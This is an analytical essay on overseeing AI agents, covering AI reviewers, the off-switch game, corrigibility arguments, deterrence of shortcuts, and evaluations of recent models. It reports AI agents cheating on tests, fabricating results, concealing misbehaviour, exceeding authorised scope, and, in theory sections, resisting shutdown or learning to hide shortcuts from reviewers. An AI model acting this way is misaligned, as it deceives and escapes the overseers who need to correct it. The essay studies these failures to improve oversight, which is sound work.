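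Burns and colleagues (2023) asked whether training a strong model on a weak model's answers could bring out abilities the strong model already had. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) gives the weak model the easier job of criticising the strong model's work, rather than providing the right answer or choosing between answers. The strong model performed better both when it used the criticism immediately and when it trained on it. A critic can be useful without being able to solve the problem, because the strong model can work out how to respond. The same may be true of an overseer who asks "what happens to orders placed during the copy?" without knowing the answer.

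These results come from reasoning and alignment benchmarks, which differ from long tasks with tools. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* compares three other ways to extend human supervision:

- In debate, AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges the arguments.
- In recursive reward modelling, learned evaluators take over part of the person's judgement.
- Process reward models assess each step of the work.

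The last approach has the best results in mathematics, where people can often verify individual steps, but steps in open-ended agent work often have no clear right answer. According to the paper, it is too early to rank the three for agents in real use.

Practice is further behind. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production. It also reports no known research on how to extend human oversight to large volumes of AI output, such as the code and experiments AI systems produce when doing research.

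### Replacing the person with an AI reviewer

A company could use another AI system as the teacher, though that system would still have to judge when to intervene. It can read every action without getting tired, and in Anthropic's study an automated check blocked far more of the dangerous commands than people did.

*ReplayRCA* (2026) tested AI supervisors that watched other agents work and could intervene. It scored each supervisor by the damage it prevented, minus a penalty for interruptions. The top two were Gemini 3.8 Flash, with a net gain of 29.1 points, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open-weight model, with 27.5. The difference is too small to rank one above the other, so an effective supervisor need not be among the largest models.

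The results don't fit the explanation that supervisors scored well by recognising each agent's style and interrupting only the weaker ones. That strategy could have worked, because all the failed runs came from the three weaker agents and most of the successful ones came from a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash. But supervisors raised false alarms in 18% of the cases where they watched the strong agent succeed (16 of 90), and in only 8% of those where they watched a weaker agent succeed (5 of 59). Removing the strong agent's runs also left the supervisors' ranking unchanged. With so few cases, the gap in false alarms could be chance. If it is real, one explanation is that the supervisors found good work by a stronger agent harder to recognise.

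The net gains depend on how often the agents fail. Only 25 of the 87 runs succeeded, so there was a lot of damage to prevent. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 runs with 50 failures, a supervisor that caught 80% of the failures would raise 40 correct alarms. With a false alarm rate of 18%, it would also raise 171 false ones, so only about one alarm in five would be real. At five minutes per alarm, a person would need over 17 hours to check them all. That is far less time than reading all 1,000 runs would take, but the person would again spend most of it on harmless work.

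Language models can intervene much more often than that. *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) compared models and people as teachers of a simulated student, the small model Qwen2.5-7B. The student wrote out its reasoning on 1,500 problems in mathematics, code debugging and brain teasers. The teacher saw the reasoning 50 characters at a time and could interrupt once with a message, and the student then continued.

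The four models tested as teachers intervened in 90% of cases, on average after only 18% of the student's reasoning. GPT-5.2 intervened in 98% of the cases where the student would have been right without help. Results were similar under different instructions, for example to intervene only if truly necessary.

The comparison with people used 30 brain teasers and 50 participants, half of whom saw the reasoning piece by piece.

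| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases with an intervention | 94% | 74% |
| Average point of intervention | 24% of the way through | 74% of the way through |
| Interventions when the student would have been right | 72% | 37% |
| Interventions that revealed the full solution | 14.2% | 5.4% |

The first row exaggerates the difference in judgement, because the student got 24 of the 30 puzzles wrong and a teacher who expected it to fail would often be right to step in. The third row is better evidence of excessive help, but it covers only six puzzles. The people weren't especially selective either. They interrupted more than a third of the attempts that would have succeeded, and did so about as often when they knew the result, sometimes to praise the student or correct a flawed step.

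Teo and colleagues criticise the models partly because too much help can stop people from learning. That matters less for an AI agent that only has to finish its current task, and revealing the full solution may be the best help a teacher can give it. The interventions didn't help the simulated student with related problems anyway. For such an agent, harm to the current task matters more. Across all three subjects, 5.4% of the interventions turned a right answer into a wrong one, while 25.5% did the reverse.

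The value of this exchange depends on the student, as it did in Vasudev and colleagues' experiments. The student here was right 43% of the time on its own. If the teacher was equally likely to intervene on its successes and failures, the interventions corrected about 45% of the failures (25.5 / 57) and spoiled about 13% of the successes (5.4 / 43). By Vasudev and colleagues' formula, help at these rates benefits only a student that fails more than about 22% of the time. An agent that fails one task in ten would do worse with this teacher than without it.

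The models did much better when they saw the complete reasoning and were told whether the answer was right. They then intervened in 54% of cases, hardly ever when the student had been right, and only 1.2% of their interventions did harm. This suggests giving the reviewer evidence about results wherever possible, such as whether the agent's code passes its tests. It doesn't show that waiting for the complete reasoning would be enough, because a real reviewer isn't told whether the answer is right.

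The supervisors in *ReplayRCA* raised false alarms far less often than these teachers interrupted correct work. The models and tasks differed, so the comparison can't show why. A company should therefore measure how often its own reviewer interrupts good work before letting the reviewer change what an agent does.

### Errors that agent and reviewer share

An AI reviewer may also have the same blind spots as the agent. This is most likely when both run on the same model, but models from different companies may have learned similar habits from similar text. If an agent assumes calendar quarters when the company uses fiscal ones, a reviewer that makes the same assumption could approve its report. Both may also believe the same false statement in a document.

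A test with planted errors, like the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, can miss this problem because the agent didn't choose those errors itself. An agent's own mistakes are often actions that would look reasonable to a similar system.

Suppose an agent makes 100 harmful errors, 40 of which come from assumptions that its reviewer shares. The reviewer catches 90% of the other 60 but only 10% of these 40:

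0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 40 = 58

The remaining 42 errors get through. A second copy of the reviewer that misses the same errors would catch none of them. A person who catches only 13.6% of errors, the average rate in Anthropic's study, would catch about six of them if they didn't share the reviewer's blind spots. A much worse reviewer can therefore add more than a second good one if it makes different mistakes.

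The person would have to read everything the reviewer had approved to catch those six, which would remove most of the savings. They could instead read a random sample large enough to discover which kinds of error the reviewer misses, then write a rule or supply a missing fact. For example, telling the reviewer once that the company uses fiscal quarters would let it catch that mistake in every later report.

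The reviewer should also have information that the agent lacked or may have misread, such as the user's original request or a list of customers in dispute. If it reads only the agent's summary, it will probably repeat the agent's misunderstanding. Sometimes only a person has the necessary information or the authority to decide, so the reviewer needs a way to pass those cases to a human instead of guessing.

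## The assumption of a benign student

Any reviewer, human or AI, relies partly on what the agent reports and when it asks for help. This was safe in Pac-Man because the student made every move the teacher advised, the teacher saw the game directly instead of relying on the student's account, and a student that announced its next move had no incentive to misreport it.

Those students were *benign*, which here means that a student has three properties:

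- It follows the advice it receives.
- It reports its state truthfully, including what it has done, what it is about to do and how sure it is.
- It doesn't choose its requests to influence the teacher.

A student can follow advice without obeying blindly. In an example from Milli and colleagues, a self-driving car should let its owner take over on a snowy road, but it shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident. An agent can question an order and still be benign, but only if it takes the answer into account.

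A report can mislead without containing a false statement. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes research by Lang and colleagues on AI systems trained on ratings from people who see only part of the situation. Such training can lead a system to present work that looks good but has hidden flaws.

An assistant's proposal might also alter its user's preferences, and the assistant may have an incentive to make those preferences easier to satisfy (Neth, 2025, *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*). For example, an agent could ask whether to finish now or spend two more hours on checks "that are probably unnecessary". The user still decides, but the wording pushes them towards finishing now.

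### Four departures

An agent can fall short of this standard without intending to deceive. The table describes four ways this could happen when an agent removes inactive customers from a database.

| Departure | Example | Rules that fail | What still helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The agent is sure that "inactive" means no purchase in a year, and is wrong | Asking when uncertain | Mistake correcting, if the teacher knows the definition |
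| Reluctance | It doubts the definition, but its training penalised questions | Every rule that waits for the student to ask | Rules under which the teacher decides when to look |
| Offloading | It asks the user to classify customers it could classify itself | Rules that answer every request | A limit or a price on questions |
| Concealment | It has deleted the wrong customers and reports success | Asking rules, predictive advising, and any review based on the agent's own account | Checks of the database itself |

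An agent may misreport its confidence by honest mistake, but it would accept a correction. Many of the models in HiL-Bench failed this way because they didn't notice that information was missing.

An agent that is reluctant to ask can look the same from outside, even if its self-assessment is perfect. In the earlier example, an error loses 20 points and a question loses 1, so an agent should ask when its chance of error is above 5%. If training subtracts another 4 points for every question, the agent learns to treat a question as losing 5, and its threshold rises to 25%. An agent that correctly estimates a 20% chance of error will then act alone, which loses the user 4 points on average, when asking would have lost 1. Better calibration wouldn't help, because the fault is in the penalty for asking. Some of the agents in HiL-Bench that noticed a gap but didn't ask may have had this problem,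 though the benchmark can't show why they went ahead.

Offloading is the opposite failure. If training rewards only finished work and asking carries no penalty, an agent can get more reward by leaving the hard parts to the user. Under mistake correcting, it could propose careless actions and let the teacher correct them. This takes time and also makes requests less informative. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) analyses a model in which asking and overseeing both carry a penalty. If the AI asks about good and bad proposals alike, a request no longer helps the human tell them apart. The human can approve both kinds, which incurs the penalty for asking without any benefit, or block both, which loses the good proposals.

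Concealment undermines more of the rules. Predictive advising learns from the student's past behaviour, so it fails if the student behaves differently when unobserved. Mistake correcting is less vulnerable, because the overseer can see the exact command before it runs. The student could still describe the command falsely and mislead an overseer who doesn't read it closely.

Rules that wait for the student to ask depend most on its honesty. A dishonest student can avoid scrutiny under these rules by staying silent, whereas it would have to mislead an attentive teacher if the teacher decided when to look. The teacher also can't tell from silence whether an agent needs no help, has missed a problem, is reluctant to ask or is hiding something. Amir and colleagues' best joint rule, in which the student chose when the teacher should look, worked because their students, which had nothing to gain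 by hiding an important state, rarely missed one.

### The off-switch game

An agent might have a reason of its own to accept oversight. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, examine when this is so, using a robot that can disable its own off switch. The argument rests on these premises:

1. The robot can carry out an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to approve it or switch the robot off.
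2. The action is worth U to the human, which may be positive or negative. Doing nothing is worth zero.
3. The robot's only aim is to benefit the human, so the action is worth U to the robot too.
4. The robot doesn't know U. It has only a range of possible values and their probabilities.
5. The human knows U and approves the action only if U isn't negative.
6. Asking costs nothing, and the human's answer is the only way to learn more about U.

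If the robot waits, the human lets through the good actions and stops the bad ones. Waiting therefore can't be worse than acting at once or switching off. It is strictly better if the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative. The advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is the smaller of two amounts:

- the probability that U is positive × the average benefit when it is
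- the probability that U is negative × the average harm when it is

Neth retells an example by Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. An assistant called Rob considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice will approve, and the hotel is then worth an average of 30 to her. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, or 8 more than booking at once.

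The advantage of asking shrinks as Rob becomes more confident. If the range is −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. Rob still has a reason to ask, but a small mistake or drawback is enough to remove it.

The human's choice also has to depend on U. If a robot believes the human, like lightning, might switch it off for reasons unrelated to its plan, waiting has no benefit and may stop a good action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool alone. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because the toddler can't judge whether the car is driving well.

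For less extreme cases, they consider a human who makes more mistakes when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is:

σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × probability of correction

Responsiveness is how much the human's chance of approving rises, on average, as U rises. A correction is a decision against the robot's best guess. The robot therefore has most reason to wait when it is uncertain and the human's approval depends strongly on U. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions about beliefs and mistakes typically unrealistic, and extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of mistakes.

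An agent that is too confident is hard to correct, but developers can't solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible, because it would then choose badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss grows faster when the robot has more actions to choose from, which is discouraging for developers whose AI agents can write any text into a tool call.

### Busy and fallible overseers

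Premises 5 and 6 rarely hold for a busy human. Garber and colleagues note that Freedman and Gleave had already shown that the main results require human feedback to take no effort. If a question takes Alice 1 unit of effort to answer, Rob should still ask in the uncertain case, where asking gains 8, but not in the confident one, where it gains 0.5. This is the same asking rule as in the section on self-assessment, and a helpful agent ought to follow it. But the decision now depends on the agent's estimate of its own uncertainty.

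Approving bad hotels also has a very different effect from refusing good ones. Suppose Alice approves every good hotel but, like the average tester in Anthropic's study, refuses only 13.6% of the bad ones. The advantage of asking falls from 8 to about 1.1 in the uncertain case, and from 0.5 to 0.07 in the confident one. It never becomes negative, because a careless approval does no more harm than Rob would have done alone. Careless approval therefore gives Rob no reason to avoid asking, but it leaves him little reason to ask if asking has any drawback.

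Wrong refusals are worse for deference. In Neth's example, a noisy channel sometimes makes Rob hear "no" when Alice said "yes", or the reverse. If each error has probability e, asking is worth 18 − 26e in the uncertain case, which is less than booking at once if e is above about 31%. In the confident case, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, and booking at once is better if e is above about 1.2%. A capable agent is usually in the confident case. An overseer who refuses good work out of caution may therefore weaken the agent's reason to ask, even in a model that otherwise favours oversight.

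### Objections to relying on uncertainty

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot might prefer to disable its off switch, learn about the human's preferences in some other way, and then decide. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection. An agent that defers because people know more about its proper goal could learn that goal by observing them. Once it has learned all it can, its uncertainty no longer gives it a reason to defer. An agent that foresees this may resist shutdown now so that it can finish learning and act later. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the argument as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's reply to CHAI, Russell's research group at Berkeley.

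One answer is that an agent that has learned what people want will do good by acting on it. In the hotel example, if Rob could work out Alice's preferences exactly from her old bookings, it would book only hotels she likes and would have no need to ask. The danger comes from an agent that learns the wrong preferences and is just as sure of them. Arbital accepts that most of the problem would go away if an AI had a starting point from which it would reliably learn the right values, but argues that nobody knows how to write one. An overseer who sees an agent ask less as it gains experience therefore can't tell from that alone whether it has learned the job or become confident in a mistake.

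*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what such a mistake can do. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which. In 10% of cases the robot also has a programming error that reverses a sign, so it values the disaster at +54. A robot with this error takes the risky action whatever the human orders, even if the order is to shut down. The disaster happens in 5% of cases, which lowers the average outcome by 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. The other 95% can add at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so the human would do better not to use the robot.

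If the designers instead hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order, the human can tell it to take the safe action and shut it down if it doesn't. This is worth 1 in the 90% of cases without the error and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average. But a robot with the error still prefers to avoid situations where the order works. Compensating the robot for shutdown so that it is indifferent doesn't reliably help, since even a trivial benefit from avoiding the switch is enough to make the robot avoid it. Carey therefore argues for shutdown mechanisms that rely on fewer assumptions, such as one small component that engineers have verified. For an AI agent, software that can stop a tool call comes closer to this than an instruction to respect the user's wishes.

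Garber and colleagues question a different premise, that the human knows everything the robot knows. In their example, an assistant has code that deletes some files. The code suits either version 1.0 or 2.0 of the operating system. The assistant knows which version the code suits, and the human knows which version the computer runs. All four combinations are equally likely.

| Computer | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
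|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75 if the assistant runs code for 1.0 without asking and waits only with code for 2.0. A perfectly helpful assistant with a perfectly rational human therefore bypasses the human half the time.

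The obvious remedy is to tell the human which code it is. Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can communicate everything it has observed, it can safely leave every decision to the human. But in some games, giving the human more information, or allowing limited communication, makes the assistant defer less. An approval prompt with a one-line summary is a form of limited communication, though the theorem doesn't show that any particular prompt makes the assistant defer less.

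An agent may avoid asking a human even when it could learn from the answer. Neth explains that the argument for deference assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcome may avoid information because it could be misleading. Developers might choose an agent like this, such as Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, out of caution, but they would then lose this particular guarantee of deference.

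Some researchers have looked for reasons to defer that don't depend on uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) builds deference into a small set of goals and proves that they are sufficient in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Christiano's suggestion that training could reward deference directly and make it a stable habit, and Thornley's proposal for agents that have no preference about how long they run. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that an agent that cares about human preferences is unlikely to be indifferent to dodging an order that expresses them. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies when to apply limited human oversight and leaves preferences aside.

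None of this shows that a given AI agent is benign. The off-switch game assumes that the robot wants what is good for the human. Neth adds that nothing in the architecture of current language models obviously corresponds to the decision rules in the theory. The game is most useful for identifying the conditions that make deference worthwhile. An overseer can influence some of these, such as how often they refuse good work and how much they know about what they are approving.

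### How much review deters a shortcut

If an overseer can't assume that an agent is benign, review may still make bad behaviour unprofitable. Suppose an agent can take a shortcut, such as claiming to have run a test that it skipped. An undetected shortcut gains g and a detected one costs f, while honest work gains zero. The overseer reviews a share r of cases at random and detects a share d of the shortcuts in them. A shortcut is then worth, on average:

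(1 − r × d) × g − r × d × f

This is negative, so that honest work is better, only if:

r × d > g / (g + f)

With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 9, the product of review frequency and detection rate has to exceed 10%.

| Detection rate | Share of cases to review |
|---|---|
| 89% | 11% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 17% | 59% |
| 13.6% | 74% |
| 5% | No amount is enough |

All of these detection rates except the 50% come from Anthropic's study of permission prompts. They are for clearly dangerous commands, and a skipped test may be harder to notice. Reviewing 74% of decisions is probably unrealistic too, because it would mean 148 reviews in a session with 200 decisions, and the detection rate in the study was only about 5% after 50 prompts. An overseer who reviewed 40 decisions well enough to catch half of the shortcuts in them would be at the threshold.

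The model assumes that penalties shape the agent's behaviour. A language-model agent whose weights stay fixed doesn't lose anything when its user discovers a shortcut. The penalty matters only if the developer uses such discoveries in training, or if the agent already tends to avoid actions that people would punish. Otherwise, review with a 5% detection rate can still stop 5% of the shortcuts it examines, but it doesn't deter the agent from taking them.

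Larger penalties reduce the number of reviews needed. With a penalty of 99 and a detection rate of 13.6%, only 7.4% of cases would need review. However, a larger penalty also increases what the agent gains by hiding a shortcut, and training might teach it to hide better instead of behaving better. If the detection rate fell from 50% to 10% as a result, five times as many cases would need review.

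False alarms weaken deterrence because they punish honest work too. If the reviewer wrongly penalises a share x of honest cases, the required share becomes:

r > g / (d × (g + f) − x × f)

With the original penalty of 9 and a detection rate of 13.6%, a false alarm rate of 5% pushes the review rate needed to deter the shortcut above 100%. The agent would do better to take the shortcut even if someone reviewed everything.

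Deterrence also requires that the agent can't predict which cases someone will review. Suppose an agent asks about 20 of its 200 decisions, and the overseer thoroughly reviews only those 20. The agent then gains from any shortcut it takes in the other 180. With a detection rate of 50%, the overseer would have to review more than 36 of those 180 at random to deter shortcuts among them. The overseer should choose the cases after the agent has acted, or choose them earlier without telling it. Actions that could do lasting harm need a check before they run, since a penalty afterwards doesn't repair the damage.

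Reviews that don't depend on requests are useful even if penalties have no effect on the agent. They can reveal an honest error or a reluctance to ask that the agent would not have reported to the overseer.

### Evidence from current systems

Recent OpenAI models have not always behaved benignly in tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids.

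The cheating made it impossible to measure what the model can do. METR tried to estimate its *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
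| As success | More than 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as robust. An overseer who judges an agent by how many tasks it appears to complete could be misled in the same way.

METR also reports that the model tended to conceal misbehaviour, based on its own observations and on incidents that OpenAI shared. According to R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its documentation for GPT-5.6. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post. METR says these conditions didn't change its conclusions, but that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

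In September 2026 OpenAI shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes went beyond the tasks that users had authorised without checking with them, and that in some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", or in how it described its work to users.

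NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model had improved in another respect, "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that Jain described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its permitted scope and letting it push through obstacles. These reports would fit the explanation that training against giving up also made the model reluctant to stop and ask. But OpenAI hadn't yet established the cause, and these press accounts all draw on the same Wall Street Journal report and give no rates.

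The fault doesn't seem to grow steadily from one model to the next. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, the version it did release, stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. These are the company's own figures, but they suggest that an overseer should test each new version of an agent instead of relying on the previous version's record.

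The evidence shows that agents sometimes exceed their authority and give false accounts of their work, but there is much less evidence about their intent. For an overseer, the useful question about intent is whether the agent's behaviour depends on the chance of discovery. A model can cheat simply because its training rewarded passing tests, and it can misreport its actions simply because it has lost track of them. METR's finding of concealment is stronger evidence of intent, especially because the model also reasoned about the environment in which METR was testing it. But METR focused on capabilities rather than alignment, and it notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Testing for intent would require comparing the same agent on the same tasks with and without an apparent chance of discovery, which the published accounts don't do.

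METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so visible, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. It partly credits this visibility to OpenAI not training the model against its written reasoning, which would give the model a reason to hide its intentions there. If later models show far fewer faults, METR might become more worried, because they may have learned to avoid detection. An ordinary overseer who finds fewer and fewer shortcuts also can't be sure whether the agent is taking fewer or hiding them better. Planted errors would at least show whether the overseer has become worse at detecting errors of that kind.
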